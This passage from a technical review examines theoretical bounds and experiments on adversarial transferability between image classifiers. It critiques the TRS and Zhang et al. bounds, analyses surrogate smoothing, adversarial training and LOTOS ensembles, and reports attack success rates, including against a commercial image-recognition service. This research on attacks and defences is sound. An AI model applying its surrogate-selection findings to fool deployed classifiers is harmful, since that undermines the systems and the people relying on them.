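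## Whether the bounds constrain real models

Nobody appears to have published the value of either cosine bound for a trained image classifier. Zhang and colleagues and *Tuning for Two Adversaries* measure curvature and gradient similarity on trained networks, but they use the measurements to explain trends rather than to compute the bounds. We can still infer a good deal about those values, because the constants in the theorems limit one another.

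### Extremes, kinks and norms

$S$, $B$ and β are extremes over every possible input, but a researcher can only check a sample. The largest cosine, gradient and curvature in a sample can't exceed the true maxima, and the smallest wrong-label loss can't be below the true minimum. Any difference between the sample values and the true ones lowers the calculated upper bound, so a bound calculated from test images could be lower than the one the theorem guarantees.

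Many image classifiers use ReLU units, and for these β is generally infinite. A ReLU network divides the input space into regions where its scores are linear, and its gradient jumps at the borders. If the jump has length $J$, then β must be at least about $J/h$ for two inputs a distance $h$ apart on either side of a border, and $h$ can be arbitrarily small. Smooth substitutes for the ReLU give a finite β, but β grows as they follow the ReLU's corner more closely. *DRIFT* also assumes a Lipschitz gradient for its base model, so it has the same problem.

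Zhang and colleagues avoid an infinite β by replacing it with the largest local curvature over the data distribution. But the proof needs the Taylor inequality to hold all the way from the clean image to the perturbed one, and the points in between usually aren't in the data distribution.

A one-pixel example shows that the theorem can then fail. Suppose there are two labels, the only clean image has brightness $p=0$, and the attacker raises the brightness by the full budget of 1. The surrogate's loss for the true label is $0.1+0.6p$, which reaches 0.7 at $p=1$, so its label flips. The target's loss rises from 0.1 with slope 5 until $p=0.02$ and then stays at 0.2, so the target keeps its label. At the clean image, both curvatures are zero and the cosine is 1. The formula gives $c_F\approx0.98$, $c_G\approx0.32$ and a guaranteed joint transfer probability of 97%, but the true probability is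 zero.

The curvature allowance is also large in typical experiments, because the proofs measure perturbations in $\ell_2$. On CIFAR-10, whose colour images have 3,072 pixel values each, a typical $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 allows perturbations with an $\ell_2$ length of up to 1.74. The curvature allowance $\beta\varepsilon^2/2$ is then about $1.5\beta$, which is below 0.69 only if $\beta$ is below 0.46.

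Zhang and colleagues state that the theorem extends to $\ell_\infty$, which is true if ε is the perturbation's $\ell_2$ length. If ε is instead the per-pixel budget, $\sqrt{2-2S}$, the $\ell_2$ distance between the unit gradients, must be replaced with their $\ell_1$ distance. The $\ell_1$ distance can be up to 55 times as large, and it can't be calculated from the cosine similarity alone.

### A lower bound that requires every attack to transfer

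The targeted lower bound in *TRS* is vacuous as printed. The untargeted bound has a less obvious problem, which the paper doesn't mention but a reader can check from the definitions.

If the attack fools the surrogate, then $\delta\cdot u_F\ge c_F$. If the target keeps its label, then $\delta\cdot u_G\le c_G$. Suppose both happen on even one image in the data distribution. Since $\delta\cdot u_F$ and $\delta\cdot u_G$ differ by at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{2-2S_{\min}}$,

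$$c_F-\varepsilon\sqrt{2-2S_{\min}} \le \delta\cdot u_G \le c_G .$$

The two fractions that the theorem subtracts add up to

$$\frac{\varepsilon(1+\alpha)-(1-\alpha)\left(c_F-\varepsilon\sqrt{2-2S_{\min}}\right)}{\varepsilon-c_G}.$$

Replacing the large bracket with $c_G$ can only make this smaller, and the numerator becomes $(1-\alpha)(\varepsilon-c_G)+2\alpha\varepsilon$. The theorem's guarantee is therefore at most

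$$-(\eta_F+\eta_G)-\frac{2\alpha\varepsilon}{\varepsilon-c_G},$$

which is never positive. (Like Markov's inequality, this step needs $\varepsilon-c_G$ to be positive.)

The untargeted bound can be positive only if every perturbation that fools the surrogate also fools the target, which means a conditional transfer rate of 100%. The same is true of the corrected targeted bound, by the same argument with the signs reversed.

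When every successful attack transfers, the union bound alone guarantees a joint probability of at least $1-\alpha-\eta_F-\eta_G$. The theorem's use of Markov's inequality only weakens this guarantee. In the earlier invented example of the lower bound, $c_F-\varepsilon\sqrt{2-2S_{\min}}$ is above $c_G$ for all four cosines, so the guarantee should have been 93% for each.

Real attacks seldom transfer every time. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Zhang and colleagues, the highest untargeted success rate from an ordinarily trained surrogate was 98.6%, against DenseNet121 with a generous budget of 16/255. Even for this pair, the bound can be positive only if every image that failed to fool the target also failed to fool the surrogate.

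### The target's most confident image

The untargeted theorem also requires $c_G<\varepsilon$. Without this condition, the formula can give impossible values. In the same invented example, raising $c_G$ from 0.1 to 0.6 with perfectly aligned gradients gives a guaranteed probability of 162%.

The condition is hard to meet because $c_G$ is a maximum over all clean images and has the length of the target's gradient in its denominator. That length is tiny where the target is confident. Write $\ell$ for the target's loss on one clean image. The losses for other labels can't be negative, so $c_G<\varepsilon$ requires

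$$\frac{\beta}{2}\varepsilon^2-\ell \;<\; \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x\ell_G\|_2 .$$

A smooth loss that never falls below zero can't be steep where it is already low. Applying the Taylor inequality to the step $-\nabla_x\ell_G/\beta$ gives $0\le \ell-\|\nabla_x\ell_G\|_2^2/(2\beta)$, so the gradient's length is at most $\sqrt{2\beta\ell}$. (This assumes that β-smoothness holds for all real inputs, including those outside the pixel range.) Substituting and solving the quadratic gives

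$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\beta/2} \;<\; (1+\sqrt2)\sqrt{\ell}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{\beta}{2}\varepsilon^2 < 5.83\,\ell .$$

This condition must hold for every clean image, so the image with the lowest loss sets the limit. If the target gives the true label a score of 99.9% on some image, $\ell$ is 0.001 there, and a budget of 0.5 requires β to be below 0.047.

A target that smooth is hard to fool. The Taylor inequality and the limit on the gradient together imply that an attack can raise the square root of the loss by at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{\beta/2}$, which is less than 0.077 here. To flip a label, the attack has to bring the loss to at least 0.69, so the clean loss must be about 0.57 or more, which corresponds to a score of at most 56% for the true label. The theorem therefore can't guarantee a joint transfer probability higher than the share of clean images on which the target's score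 for the true label is this low, and that share is small for an accurate, confident classifier.

### Where the upper bound applies

The upper bound depends on $\ell_{\min}$, which is usually small for real models. In the untargeted theorem, $\ell_{\min}$ is the smallest loss that either model gives to any wrong label on a clean image, so a few images on which a model is uncertain can make it small.

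Two observations can together show that the untargeted theorem doesn't apply to a pair of models with orthogonal gradients. Suppose an attack within the budget flips the label of an image on which one of the models gave the true label a score of 99%. The loss rose from 0.01 to at least 0.69, so $\varepsilon B$ is at least 0.68. The theorem requires $\ell_{\min}$ to exceed the term containing $B$ in the denominator, which is then at least $1.71\times0.68\approx1.17$. If either model gives a wrong label a score above 31% on any clean image, $\ell_{\min}$ is too small.

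Undefended image classifiers commonly meet both conditions. We could restrict $\ell_{\min}$ to images that both models label correctly, since only these count towards the joint transfer probability. This excludes misclassified images but keeps ambiguous ones, such as one where the true label scores 45% and a wrong label 40%.

### Comparison with a bound for one model

Where the upper bound applies, it is useful only when it is smaller than the simpler bound from earlier, $\xi_F/(\ell_{\min}-2\varepsilon B)$, which does not depend on the target. The table compares the two for $\varepsilon B=2$, $\beta=0$ and an average clean loss of 0.1 for each model.

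| $\ell_{\min}$ | Theorem, aligned gradients | Theorem, orthogonal gradients | One model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 12.6% | 10% |
| 4.3 | 67% | 22.6% | 33.3% |

With $\ell_{\min}=5$, a defender gets a better guarantee by ignoring the second model than by using the theorem. With $\ell_{\min}=4.3$, the theorem gives the better guarantee if the gradients are orthogonal.

To find where it wins in general, write $r=\sqrt{(1+S_{\max})/2}$ and let both models have the same average loss $\xi$. The theorem gives a lower figure when

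$$\frac{2\xi}{\ell_{\min}-(1+r)\varepsilon B-\beta\varepsilon^2} < \frac{\xi}{\ell_{\min}-2\varepsilon B}.$$

Cross-multiplying gives $\ell_{\min}<(3-r)\varepsilon B-\beta\varepsilon^2$. The theorem's own figure must also be below one. It therefore improves on the simpler bound only in the window

$$(1+r)\varepsilon B+\beta\varepsilon^2+2\xi \;<\; \ell_{\min} \;<\; (3-r)\varepsilon B-\beta\varepsilon^2 .$$

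The simpler bound doesn't apply in the part of this window where $\ell_{\min}$ is at most $2\varepsilon B$. For the table's values and orthogonal gradients, the window runs from 3.61 to 4.59. An $\ell_{\min}$ in this range means that the highest score either model gives to a wrong label on any clean image is between about 1.0% and 2.7%.

Curvature narrows the window from both sides. In this example the window closes once $\beta\varepsilon^2$ reaches 0.49, so with an $\ell_2$ budget of 1.74 it stays open only if $\beta$ is below 0.16. The general limit on $\beta$ for orthogonal gradients, derived earlier, is $0.29B/\varepsilon$.

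Measurements of individual models suggest that many would exceed this limit. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) tracked how a model's gradient turns during PGD, an attack that takes many small gradient steps. The two main models were adversarially trained, meaning trained on attacked images. At the first step, the mean cosine between gradients was 0.76 for the model trained with a budget of 0.1 and 0.20 for the one trained with a budget of 0.2.

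When a gradient $g$ turns until its cosine with its original direction is 0.20, it changes by at least 98% of its original length. If this happens within a distance ε, the smoothness constant β is at least $0.98\|g\|_2/\varepsilon$. A β this large closes the window wherever the gradient is at least 30% as long as the maximum, $B$.

### Direction instead of magnitude

Supporters can reply that the theorems are meant to show whether transfer rises or falls, not how much of it there will be. *TRS* draws its conclusions from whether each term raises or lowers the bounds, and Zhang and colleagues describe the lower bound as a tool for analysing why surrogates with a little adversarial training transfer well. A designer can get a good idea for a training method from a loose bound.

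A rising lower bound doesn't imply a rising probability of transfer. If the bound increases from −3 to −1, any transfer rate is still possible. Yao and colleagues make a similar point about another bound in *TRS*, an upper bound based on the distance between clean and perturbed images. Loosening that bound doesn't necessarily increase the quantity it limits.

It can also be unclear whether a change in smoothness raises or lowers the bound. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* restates the upper bound as a sum of two fractions, one for each model, with separate values of the average loss, gradient bound and curvature. More curvature in the target makes the denominator of the target's fraction smaller, which raises the bound. The paper nevertheless concludes that the bound falls when the target becomes less smooth. This conclusion relies on a less smooth target also having gradients less similar to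 the surrogate's, and the formula does not determine which effect is larger.

Evidence about direction therefore has to come from measured transfer. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* compared which parts of an image different classifiers are sensitive to under attack. The similarity was near zero for any pair that included an ordinary classifier, and consistently positive between adversarially trained classifiers, even with different architectures. Attacks also transferred better between adversarially trained classifiers than in the other pairs, where transfer was weak.

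The adversarial training result agrees with the direction the cosine bounds suggest, but adversarial training changes smoothness and gradient size as well as alignment. The first-order formula predicts the same effect of alignment without β, so the result doesn't specifically support the bounds.

### Predicting whether one example will transfer

Each bound gives a single number for a pair of models, so an attacker can't use it to choose between adversarial examples. Katzir and Elovici (2021) argue in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* that nobody can reliably make that choice without knowing the target's weights.

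In one experiment, a surrogate and 100 target networks were trained to recognise handwritten digits, with the same architecture, algorithm and training data. Only their random starting weights differed. Then 100 adversarial examples were made from each of 1,000 images. On average, an example fooled 8% of the targets. In a similar experiment on CIFAR-10 the figure was 36%, and examples that fooled every target were extremely rare.

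In another test, they attacked the same photographs using two surrogates that differed only in their starting weights. The outcomes on the targets agreed 80% of the time for untargeted attacks and 82% for targeted ones. After they dropped the examples that fooled no target with either surrogate, agreement fell to 27% and 14%. They conclude that transfer is of little use to attackers who must not fail, such as someone trying to get past an airport's face recognition system.

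Agreement falls partly because the exclusion removes cases where one surrogate correctly predicts the other's failure. Two independent attacks that each succeed 17% of the time agree in 72% of all cases, but in only 9% of the cases where at least one succeeds. The attack, a version of HopSkipJump, also produces examples very close to the surrogate's decision boundary, which are less likely to transfer than examples that a model mislabels with high confidence.

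Some of the results suggest that transfer rates are predictable. In the digit experiment, the standard deviation of an example's transfer rate was 0.02 among examples made from the same image and 0.18 among all examples. The starting image seems to affect the transfer rate much more than the perturbation does. But the rates are predictable only across targets of a similar kind. The same digit examples fooled 74% of random forests on average, and the correlation between an example's transfer rate to networks and its rate to forests was only 0.24.

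*Ranking the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Levy, Amit, Elovici and colleagues, 2022) takes on the more modest task of finding the examples most likely to work. The attacker makes examples on one surrogate, runs them through three others, and ranks them by the average score those three models give the true label, lowest first. In nearly all the main tests, every surrogate had a different architecture from the target.

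Without ranking the adversarial examples, transfer could be poor even between similar models. In one ImageNet test with a per-pixel budget of 1/255, examples fooled the surrogate 98% of the time but a target with the same architecture only about 20% of the time. Across four image datasets and five architectures, the ranking came close to an ideal one based on the target's own outputs, and the few top-ranked examples often fooled the target almost every time. Two rankings that used only the original surrogate were useful in 45 of 100 combinations, and only for choosing a single example.

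These findings are compatible with those of Katzir and Elovici. An attacker with thousands of images to choose from can pick the ones that fool every model they try. The person at the airport has to use their own face, and can only choose between perturbations. If the starting image matters as much in general as it did for the digits, choosing between perturbations will help much less than choosing between images.

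The ranking is closer to the statistical approach of testing an example on models not used to make it, since it uses neither gradient similarity nor smoothness. Gradient alignment, by comparison, was a weak predictor for individual images in *The Scissors Effect*.

### What a useful bound would need

Comparing the two models image by image would avoid the lower bound's all-or-nothing behaviour. If $S(x)$ is the cosine at image $x$, and $g(x)$ is the fraction whose maximum defines $c_G$ in the untargeted theorem, the same steps prove that the joint transfer probability is at least

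$$\Pr\left(F(x')\ne y \;\text{ and }\; \delta\cdot u_F-\varepsilon\sqrt{2-2S(x)}>g(x)\right)-\eta_F-\eta_G .$$

This can take any value up to one, and a single failed transfer doesn't ruin it. But the square root still makes the bound too pessimistic. Even when δ points exactly along the surrogate's gradient, the expression guarantees some increase on the target only if the cosine is above 0.5, and the ImageNet networks discussed earlier had cosines close to zero.

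The bound is tighter if it accounts for the perturbation's direction. If $\delta$ has length $\varepsilon$ and makes an angle $\varphi$ with the surrogate's gradient, and the two gradients are an angle $\theta$ apart, the movement along the target's gradient is at least $\varepsilon\cos(\varphi+\theta)$, provided $\varphi+\theta \le 180^\circ$. For a step exactly along the surrogate's gradient, this lower bound is $\varepsilon S(x)$, as in the first-order formula. When $S(x) = 0.8$, it is $0.8\varepsilon$, compared with $0.37\varepsilon$ from the bound with the square root.

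β needs replacing as well, preferably with something that is finite for ReLU networks and describes only the region the attack can reach. One candidate is the actual error of the linear prediction for a given step. However, measuring that error means running the target on the perturbed image, and anyone who can do this already knows whether the attack worked.

A bound is therefore worth calculating only if it covers something that direct testing can't. An ensemble's defender has access to all its base models and can run the known attacks, but these tests can't guarantee protection against attacks nobody has tried. That guarantee requires a proven limit on curvature or loss throughout the perturbation budget, and measurements at sampled points don't provide one. An attacker has no access to the target, so they must assume what it is likely to be, and they can partly check that assumption on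 other models.

Researchers could test such a bound by calculating it for many pairs of trained networks and comparing it with the observed transfer rates. The comparison should include the single-model bound, because a bound that uses both models may give a weaker guarantee.

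## Whether smoother models transfer more or less

As β falls, the upper bound on transfer falls and the lower bound rises. This narrows the range of possible transfer rates, but the true rate could still rise or fall. For example, if the bounds are 10% and 90% for a rough pair of models and 30% and 60% for a smooth pair, transfer may have dropped from 80% to 40% or risen from 20% to 50%. *TRS* relies on the upper bound to recommend smoothness as a defence, while Zhang and colleagues rely on the lower bound to recommend it to attackers.

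The two recommendations also concern different models. *TRS* uses one β for both models and recommends making every model in an ensemble smooth. Zhang and colleagues' recommendation covers only the surrogate, because that is the model an attacker can choose. Their lower bound replaces β in the *TRS* formula with each model's largest local curvature over the data. The current version of their proof corrects an error in the original. Lower curvature in the surrogate raises $c_F$ and therefore the bound.

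This happens because an attack can fool a rough surrogate by exploiting its curvature, without moving far along its gradient. Suppose the loss has to rise by 0.5, the gradient has length 1 and the perturbation budget is 0.8. If the loss is linear, the perturbation must move at least 0.5 along the gradient. If the curvature is 1.25, it may need to move only 0.1, because the curvature can supply the other 0.4. Moving along the surrogate's gradient also raises the loss of a target with a similar gradient, but exploiting the surrogate's curvature may not. This reasoning holds even though the bound can be positive only when every successful attack transfers.

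### The rise and fall under adversarial training

A model trained on slightly perturbed images often makes a better surrogate than an ordinary one, but a model trained on strongly perturbed images does not. To explain this, Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet18 surrogates on CIFAR-10 with $\ell_2$ training budgets from 0.01 to 1, and ResNet50 surrogates on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with budgets from 0.05 to 5. On both datasets, transfer rose and then fell as the training budget increased.

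The same pattern appeared in commercial systems. With a per-pixel attack budget of 8/255, adversarial examples from an ordinary ImageNette surrogate fooled Alibaba Cloud's image-recognition service 18.6% of the time. Adversarially training the surrogate with a budget of 1 raised this to 35.0%, but a budget of 5 lowered it to 15.6%.

They attribute this to two opposing effects of adversarial training. As the training budget grows, the surrogate's average local curvature drops steeply at first, then levels off because the model is already very smooth. The average cosine similarity between its gradients and the targets' gradients declines gradually throughout. Transfer therefore improves while curvature is falling quickly, and worsens once the loss of alignment outweighs the small remaining gains in smoothness.

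To explain the drop in curvature, they split the training loss into the clean loss and the largest rise that a perturbation can cause. If the clean image is a local minimum of the loss, its gradient is zero and the rise is about $\sigma\varepsilon^2/2$, where σ is the local curvature and ε here is the training budget. Minimising the total then penalises curvature, more strongly at larger budgets. But the gradient at a training image usually isn't exactly zero. A gradient of length $g$ adds $\varepsilon g$ to the rise, and this term exceeds the curvature term when ε is below $2g/\sigma$. At the smallest training budgets, adversarial training may therefore shorten gradients more directly than it reduces curvature.

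Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss of alignment to a shift in the training data. Larger budgets produce training images further from natural ones, so the surrogate learns from different data than the target does. In support, they found that surrogates and targets align better when both have had adversarial training. With an adversarially trained VGG16 as the target, the average cosine was 0.13 for an ordinary ResNet18 surrogate and 0.18 for an adversarially trained surrogate. In a transfer test with a similar pair, matching the surrogate's training to the target's raised the success rate from 22% to 70%. An attacker therefore can't rely on one amount of adversarial training being best without knowing how the target was trained.

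### Other ways of training the surrogate

They also tried methods that change smoothness without changing the training data. Input gradient regularisation penalises the length of the loss's gradient with respect to the input, and Jacobian regularisation penalises the derivatives of the raw scores with respect to the input. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for weights whose loss stays low under the worst small change to those weights. Two other methods change the training data: mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, and label smoothing, which trains the model to be less than fully confident in the true label.

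The table gives untargeted results on CIFAR-10 for ResNet18 surrogates and an attack budget of 8/255.

| Surrogate's training | Success against ResNet50 | Success against VGG16 | Average cosine with VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.9% | 71.4% | 0.14 |
| Input gradient regularisation | 96.0% | 93.2% | 0.14 |
| Jacobian regularisation | 94.1% | 91.3% | 0.19 |
| SAM | 97.5% | 94.1% | 0.20 |
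| SAM with Jacobian regularisation | 98.6% | 96.6% | 0.22 |
| Label smoothing, strongest | 50.7% | 46.8% | 0.05 |
| Mixup, strongest | 31.3% | 27.6% | 0.04 |

(The cosines for label smoothing and mixup may come from weaker settings than the success rates.)

Input gradient regularisation provides the best evidence that smoothness helps an attacker. It left the gradient cosine similarity with VGG16 almost unchanged but greatly reduced curvature, and transfer success rose by 22 percentage points. Smoothness alone isn't enough, though. Label smoothing also reduced curvature, but the cosine similarity fell by two-thirds and attacks transferred much less often.

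The results are less consistent when SAM is compared with the two input-based methods. On CIFAR-10, both make the model much smoother than SAM does, yet SAM beat Jacobian regularisation in 11 of 12 untargeted comparisons. On ImageNette, Jacobian regularisation beat SAM in all 12. Zhang and colleagues conclude that neither smoothness nor alignment alone determines transfer, which qualifies the advice from Demontis and colleagues to choose strongly regularised surrogates. Combining SAM with one of the input-based methods generally worked best on both datasets. The advantage also held with AutoAttack, a collection of several attacks, where combining SAM with Jacobian regularisation raised success against ResNet50 from 62.9% to 90.4%.

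A higher cosine between the surrogate's and target's gradients isn't enough for better transfer either. When the target was a VGG16 trained with mixup, switching from an ordinary surrogate to a mixup surrogate raised the average cosine from 0.04 to 0.16, but in the transfer test on such targets it lowered success from 69% to 54%. Mixup mostly increased the surrogates' curvature on CIFAR-10, which could explain the lower success, although mixup also changes other properties of the model.

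### Correlations across surrogates

To measure the combined effect, Zhang and colleagues calculated correlations across their surrogates, separately for each target and attack budget. These are the results for ResNet50 on CIFAR-10. A positive correlation with smoothness here means smoother surrogates transfer better.

| Attack budget | Correlation with cosine | Correlation with smoothness | Variation explained by both |
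|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0.91 | 0.54 | 91% |
| 8/255 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 89% |
| 16/255 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 88% |

Based on the squared correlations, the cosine alone explains 83% of the variation at 4/255, and smoothness adds another 8 percentage points. At 16/255, the cosine explains only 58%, and smoothness adds 30 points. This fits the Taylor inequality, since curvature matters more over longer steps. On ImageNette, the two factors together explained 69% to 85% of the variation.

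These figures describe the surrogates in the study and may not predict results for new ones. Surrogates trained by the same method at different strengths resemble each other, so they aren't independent observations. Each method also changes several properties at once, including gradient length and confidence, and a regression can't separate the effect of curvature from that of a property it omits.

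The other factors they considered, clean accuracy and the attack's success on the surrogate, correlated only weakly with transfer. Both may still matter, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept the models accurate and used a strong attack, so neither factor could vary much.

### Local curvature, gradient length and confidence

Gradient length is an especially likely confounder because input gradient regularisation penalises it directly. Zhang and colleagues argue that this also reduces curvature, by approximating the Hessian with a matrix built from the gradient $g$ whose largest eigenvalue is $\|g\|_2^2$. This approximation is poor for confident models. For a linear classifier with two labels that gives the true label a score of $p$, the local curvature is

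$$\sigma = \frac{p}{1-p}\,\|g\|_2^2 ,$$

which is 99 times the squared gradient length when $p$ is 0.99. For a fixed $p$, the two still shrink together, and the measurements confirm that the regulariser lowers curvature.

Confidence also affects local curvature without affecting transfer. Suppose this classifier has a weight vector of length 1 and gives an image a raw score of 3, so that $p$ is 95.3% and the local curvature is 0.045. Doubling all the weights and the bias raises the raw score to 6 and lowers the local curvature to 0.010, but it also raises β, which this model reaches at its decision boundary, from 0.25 to 1. The classifier is now smoother as measured by local curvature, though not by β. Its labels and gradient directions haven't changed, so a step of fixed length along the gradient transfers exactly as before.

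### Transfer between models with a small gradient bound

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *LOTOS*, studied gradient length rather than curvature. They found that lowering a model's Lipschitz constant makes it harder to fool but makes attacks transfer more often between models. Their theoretical argument is short. If both losses have gradient bound $B$, the attack changes each by at most $B\varepsilon$, so

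$$\big|\mathbb{E}\,\ell_F(x',y)-\mathbb{E}\,\ell_G(x',y)\big| \;\le\; 2B\varepsilon+\big|\mathbb{E}\,\ell_F(x,y)-\mathbb{E}\,\ell_G(x,y)\big| .$$

As $B$ shrinks, the two models' average losses on attacked images must stay closer together. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues suggest that this might mean more transfer, but it could equally mean that the attack fails on both models. If $B$ is zero, the attack changes neither loss and nothing transfers. Two models can also have the same average loss while making mistakes on different images.

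The experiment is more informative. They trained groups of three ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 while clipping the spectral norm of each layer to a value $C$. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which a layer can stretch its input, so clipping it lowers an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. That bound can remain loose because ResNet-18 adds each block's input to its output. With $C=1$, a two-layer block can still stretch distances by a factor of 2, and the network's eight blocks together by a factor of 256.

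They attacked each network with 50-step PGD and tested the resulting adversarial examples on the other two. As $C$ fell, each network resisted attacks better, but the conditional transfer rate between them rose. This happened with and without batch normalisation, a common type of layer that makes clipping less accurate.

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025), in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, calls the effect a "double-edged sword" for ensembles. The thesis also describes a case where increased transfer helps. One method of removing selected training data from a model works better when adversarial examples transfer from the original model to a model retrained without that data.

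### Making corresponding layers respond to different directions

The paper's training method, LOTOS, is meant to keep the benefit of clipping without the extra transfer. For each pair of models, it finds the input direction that a layer in one model stretches most, and adds a penalty to the usual loss if the corresponding layer in the other model stretches that direction by more than a set amount. In the main experiments, that amount is 0.8 when each layer's overall limit is 1.

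Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues give a theorem to justify penalising only one direction in convolutional layers, which apply a small filter across an image. It states that if one of two such layers barely responds to the direction the other stretches most, it also responds weakly to the next few.

The theorem is false as stated. For signals of 1,000 values, the filter $(1,0,1)$ stretches the constant signal and the signal that alternates between $+1$ and $-1$ equally, and more than any other. The filter $(1,-1,0)$ turns the constant signal into zero but doubles the alternating one, although the theorem limits that stretch to 0.34. The error comes from assuming that the most-stretched directions always have neighbouring frequencies. But in experiments, penalising 15 directions instead of one reduced transfer by less than a percentage point, so penalising only one seems to work in practice.

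The ensembles were tested with attacks from separately trained surrogates, half ordinary and half clipped. The table shows robust accuracy, the share of images the target labelled correctly before the attack that it still labels correctly afterwards. These networks have no batch normalisation.

| Target's training | One model | Three models | Nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.1% | 16.4% | 17.0% |
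| Clipped, $C=1$ | 26.2% | 26.4% | 27.5% |
| LOTOS | – | 32.2% | 45.1% |

Adding more models to an ensemble barely helped unless the models were trained with LOTOS. This was equally true of ordinary and clipped models, so the results don't show that clipping removes a benefit that ordinary ensembles have.

With batch normalisation, LOTOS added little to clipping. Three ordinary models had a robust accuracy of 30.3%, three clipped models 35.2% and three LOTOS models 36.3%. The paper's headline gain of 6 points is measured against ordinary models, and clipping alone accounts for 4.9 of those points. Adding LOTOS to the *TRS* training method with clipping did more, raising robust accuracy from 35.9% to 41.5% while lowering clean accuracy from 94.1% to 92.7%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the same addition raised robust accuracy from 16.3% to 20.7% but lowered clean accuracy by almost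 6 points.

### The surrogate's smoothness and the target's

An appendix to *LOTOS* contains the most useful evidence on the dispute because it varies the surrogate's clipping separately from the target's. The figures are again the robust accuracy of ensembles of three models, so a lower figure means a more successful attack.

| Surrogate's clipping | Ordinary target | Clipped target, $C=1$ | LOTOS target |
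|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3% | 39.0% | 43.8% |
| 1.5 | 13.1% | 19.8% | 27.1% |
| 1.2 | 13.2% | 15.9% | 22.9% |
| 1.0 | 13.6% | 13.9% | 20.5% |
| 0.8 | 15.7% | 12.9% | 18.5% |

When the defender clips the target, attacks from an ordinary surrogate transfer less, and the target's robust accuracy rises from 19.3% to 39.0%. When the attacker clips the surrogate instead, attacks transfer more, and the ordinary target's robust accuracy falls to between 13% and 16%.

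This asymmetry fits the first-order formula, in which the damage depends on the length of the target's gradient but not the surrogate's. Smoothing the surrogate can therefore change only the attack's direction, and it seems to remove some of the peculiarities that don't transfer.

The first and fourth rows also show that clipping helps little when the attacker's surrogate is clipped too. Against such a surrogate, the clipped target's robust accuracy is 13.9%, almost the same as an ordinary target's 13.6%. A defender who tested only against ordinary surrogates would see a 20-point improvement and miss this weakness. LOTOS keeps an advantage of about 7 points, but its robust accuracy falls from 43.8% to 20.5%.

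On the ordinary target, the attack is strongest with a clipping value of 1.5 and weakens as clipping tightens to 0.8. Transfer also rises and then falls under adversarial training, but clipping leaves the training data unchanged, so data shift can't be the only reason that transfer eventually declines. With very strong clipping, the surrogate may be too limited to learn the features that an ordinary target uses.

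### Whether joint and conditional transfer move in opposite directions

The two sides could both be right if smoothing makes each model harder to fool, which on its own lowers the joint transfer probability, but raises the conditional transfer rate among the attacks that still fool the surrogate. Among images that both models label correctly, let $f$ be the share on which the attack fools the surrogate, and let $t$ be the share of those successful attacks that also fool the target. The joint rate is then $ft$. If smoothing lowers $f$ from 100% to 60% and raises $t$ from 50% to 75%, the joint rate falls from 50% to 45%. If $f$ falls only to 90%, with the same rise in $t$, the joint rate rises to 67.5%.

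The relationship between the joint and conditional rates therefore depends on the attack budget. An attack with a large budget fools even a smooth surrogate almost every time, so the two rates are nearly equal and must move together. They have more room to diverge when the budget is small.

Zhang and colleagues' results may show a ceiling on transfer set by how often the attack fools the surrogate itself. With DenseNet121 as the target, input gradient regularisation of the surrogate lowered the attack's success rate from 70.7% to 63.7% at a budget of 4/255, but raised it from 93.0% to 96.9% at 8/255. At 4/255, success rates across the four targets ranged only from 55.6% to 63.7% with the regularised surrogate, compared with 42.3% to 70.7% with the ordinary one. A surrogate that resisted about a third of the attacks would produce such a ceiling, but the paper doesn't list how often the attack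 fooled each surrogate, so the ceiling is only a guess.

These success rates can't be joint probabilities over all test images, because some exceed the surrogates' clean test accuracy of about 95%. They presumably exclude images that a model mislabels without any attack.

The clipping results count against the reconciliation, at least at the budget used there. The attack fools the target 80.7% of the time when neither model has clipping and 86.1% of the time when both have $C=1$. These figures include any attacks that fool the target but not the surrogate, which are unusual. For the joint rate to have fallen, this would have to happen on at least 5.4% of the images when both models have clipping. It is more likely that smoothing both models raised the joint rate as well as the conditional rate.

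Mild smoothing can raise the joint transfer probability, but much stronger smoothing must lower it. Once $B\varepsilon$ is smaller than the rise in loss needed to flip an image's label, no attack within the budget can work on that image. As this becomes true of more images, the probability must fall towards zero, however similar the models are. So there is no general rule about whether smoother models transfer more or less.

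Smoothing also changes which images the conditional rate counts. As in the earlier comparison of a strong and a weak attack, the rate can rise because only images near the decision boundaries are left, even if the models have become no more alike. This change in the images counted can't explain the whole effect of clipping. Switching from an ordinary to a clipped surrogate cut the same clipped target's robust accuracy from 39.0% to 13.9%, and robust accuracy doesn't depend on whether the attack fooled the surrogate.

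### An experiment that could settle the question

Researchers could train surrogates and targets at several levels of smoothness, then attack every target from every surrogate at several $\ell_2$ budgets. The clipping test covers five levels of clipping for the surrogates but only one for the targets. For each image, researchers would record both models' labels before and after the attack. From these labels they could compute the joint probability, the conditional rate and the attack's success on the surrogate, and find the budget at which the joint probability changes direction.

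Comparing the surrogates only on images where the attack fools all of them would remove the selection effect. If the conditional rate still rises with smoothness on this fixed set, perturbations from smoother surrogates must themselves transfer better. If the rise disappears, smoothing was mostly filtering out the harder images.

The experiment would also need to vary gradient length and curvature separately, which neither study did. Researchers could replace ReLU units with smooth activation functions, then penalise curvature along the attack path while holding the average gradient length steady, and then do the reverse. They would also need to match the models' confidence, since rescaling a model's scores changes its measured curvature without changing its predictions. If lower curvature improved a surrogate at a fixed gradient length and cosine, that would support Zhang and colleagues'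 explanation. If only shorter gradients helped, the benefit they attribute to curvature would probably come from another effect of regularisation.

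## Whether orthogonal gradients protect an ensemble

An ensemble usually averages its base models' label probabilities and outputs the label with the highest average. If the base models have different weaknesses, a perturbation that fools one may not fool the others, and the average may still favour the true label. Researchers were already training ensembles for this kind of diversity before *TRS* proved its bounds. The upper bound gave them a reason to make the base models smoother as well.

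### Earlier diversity training

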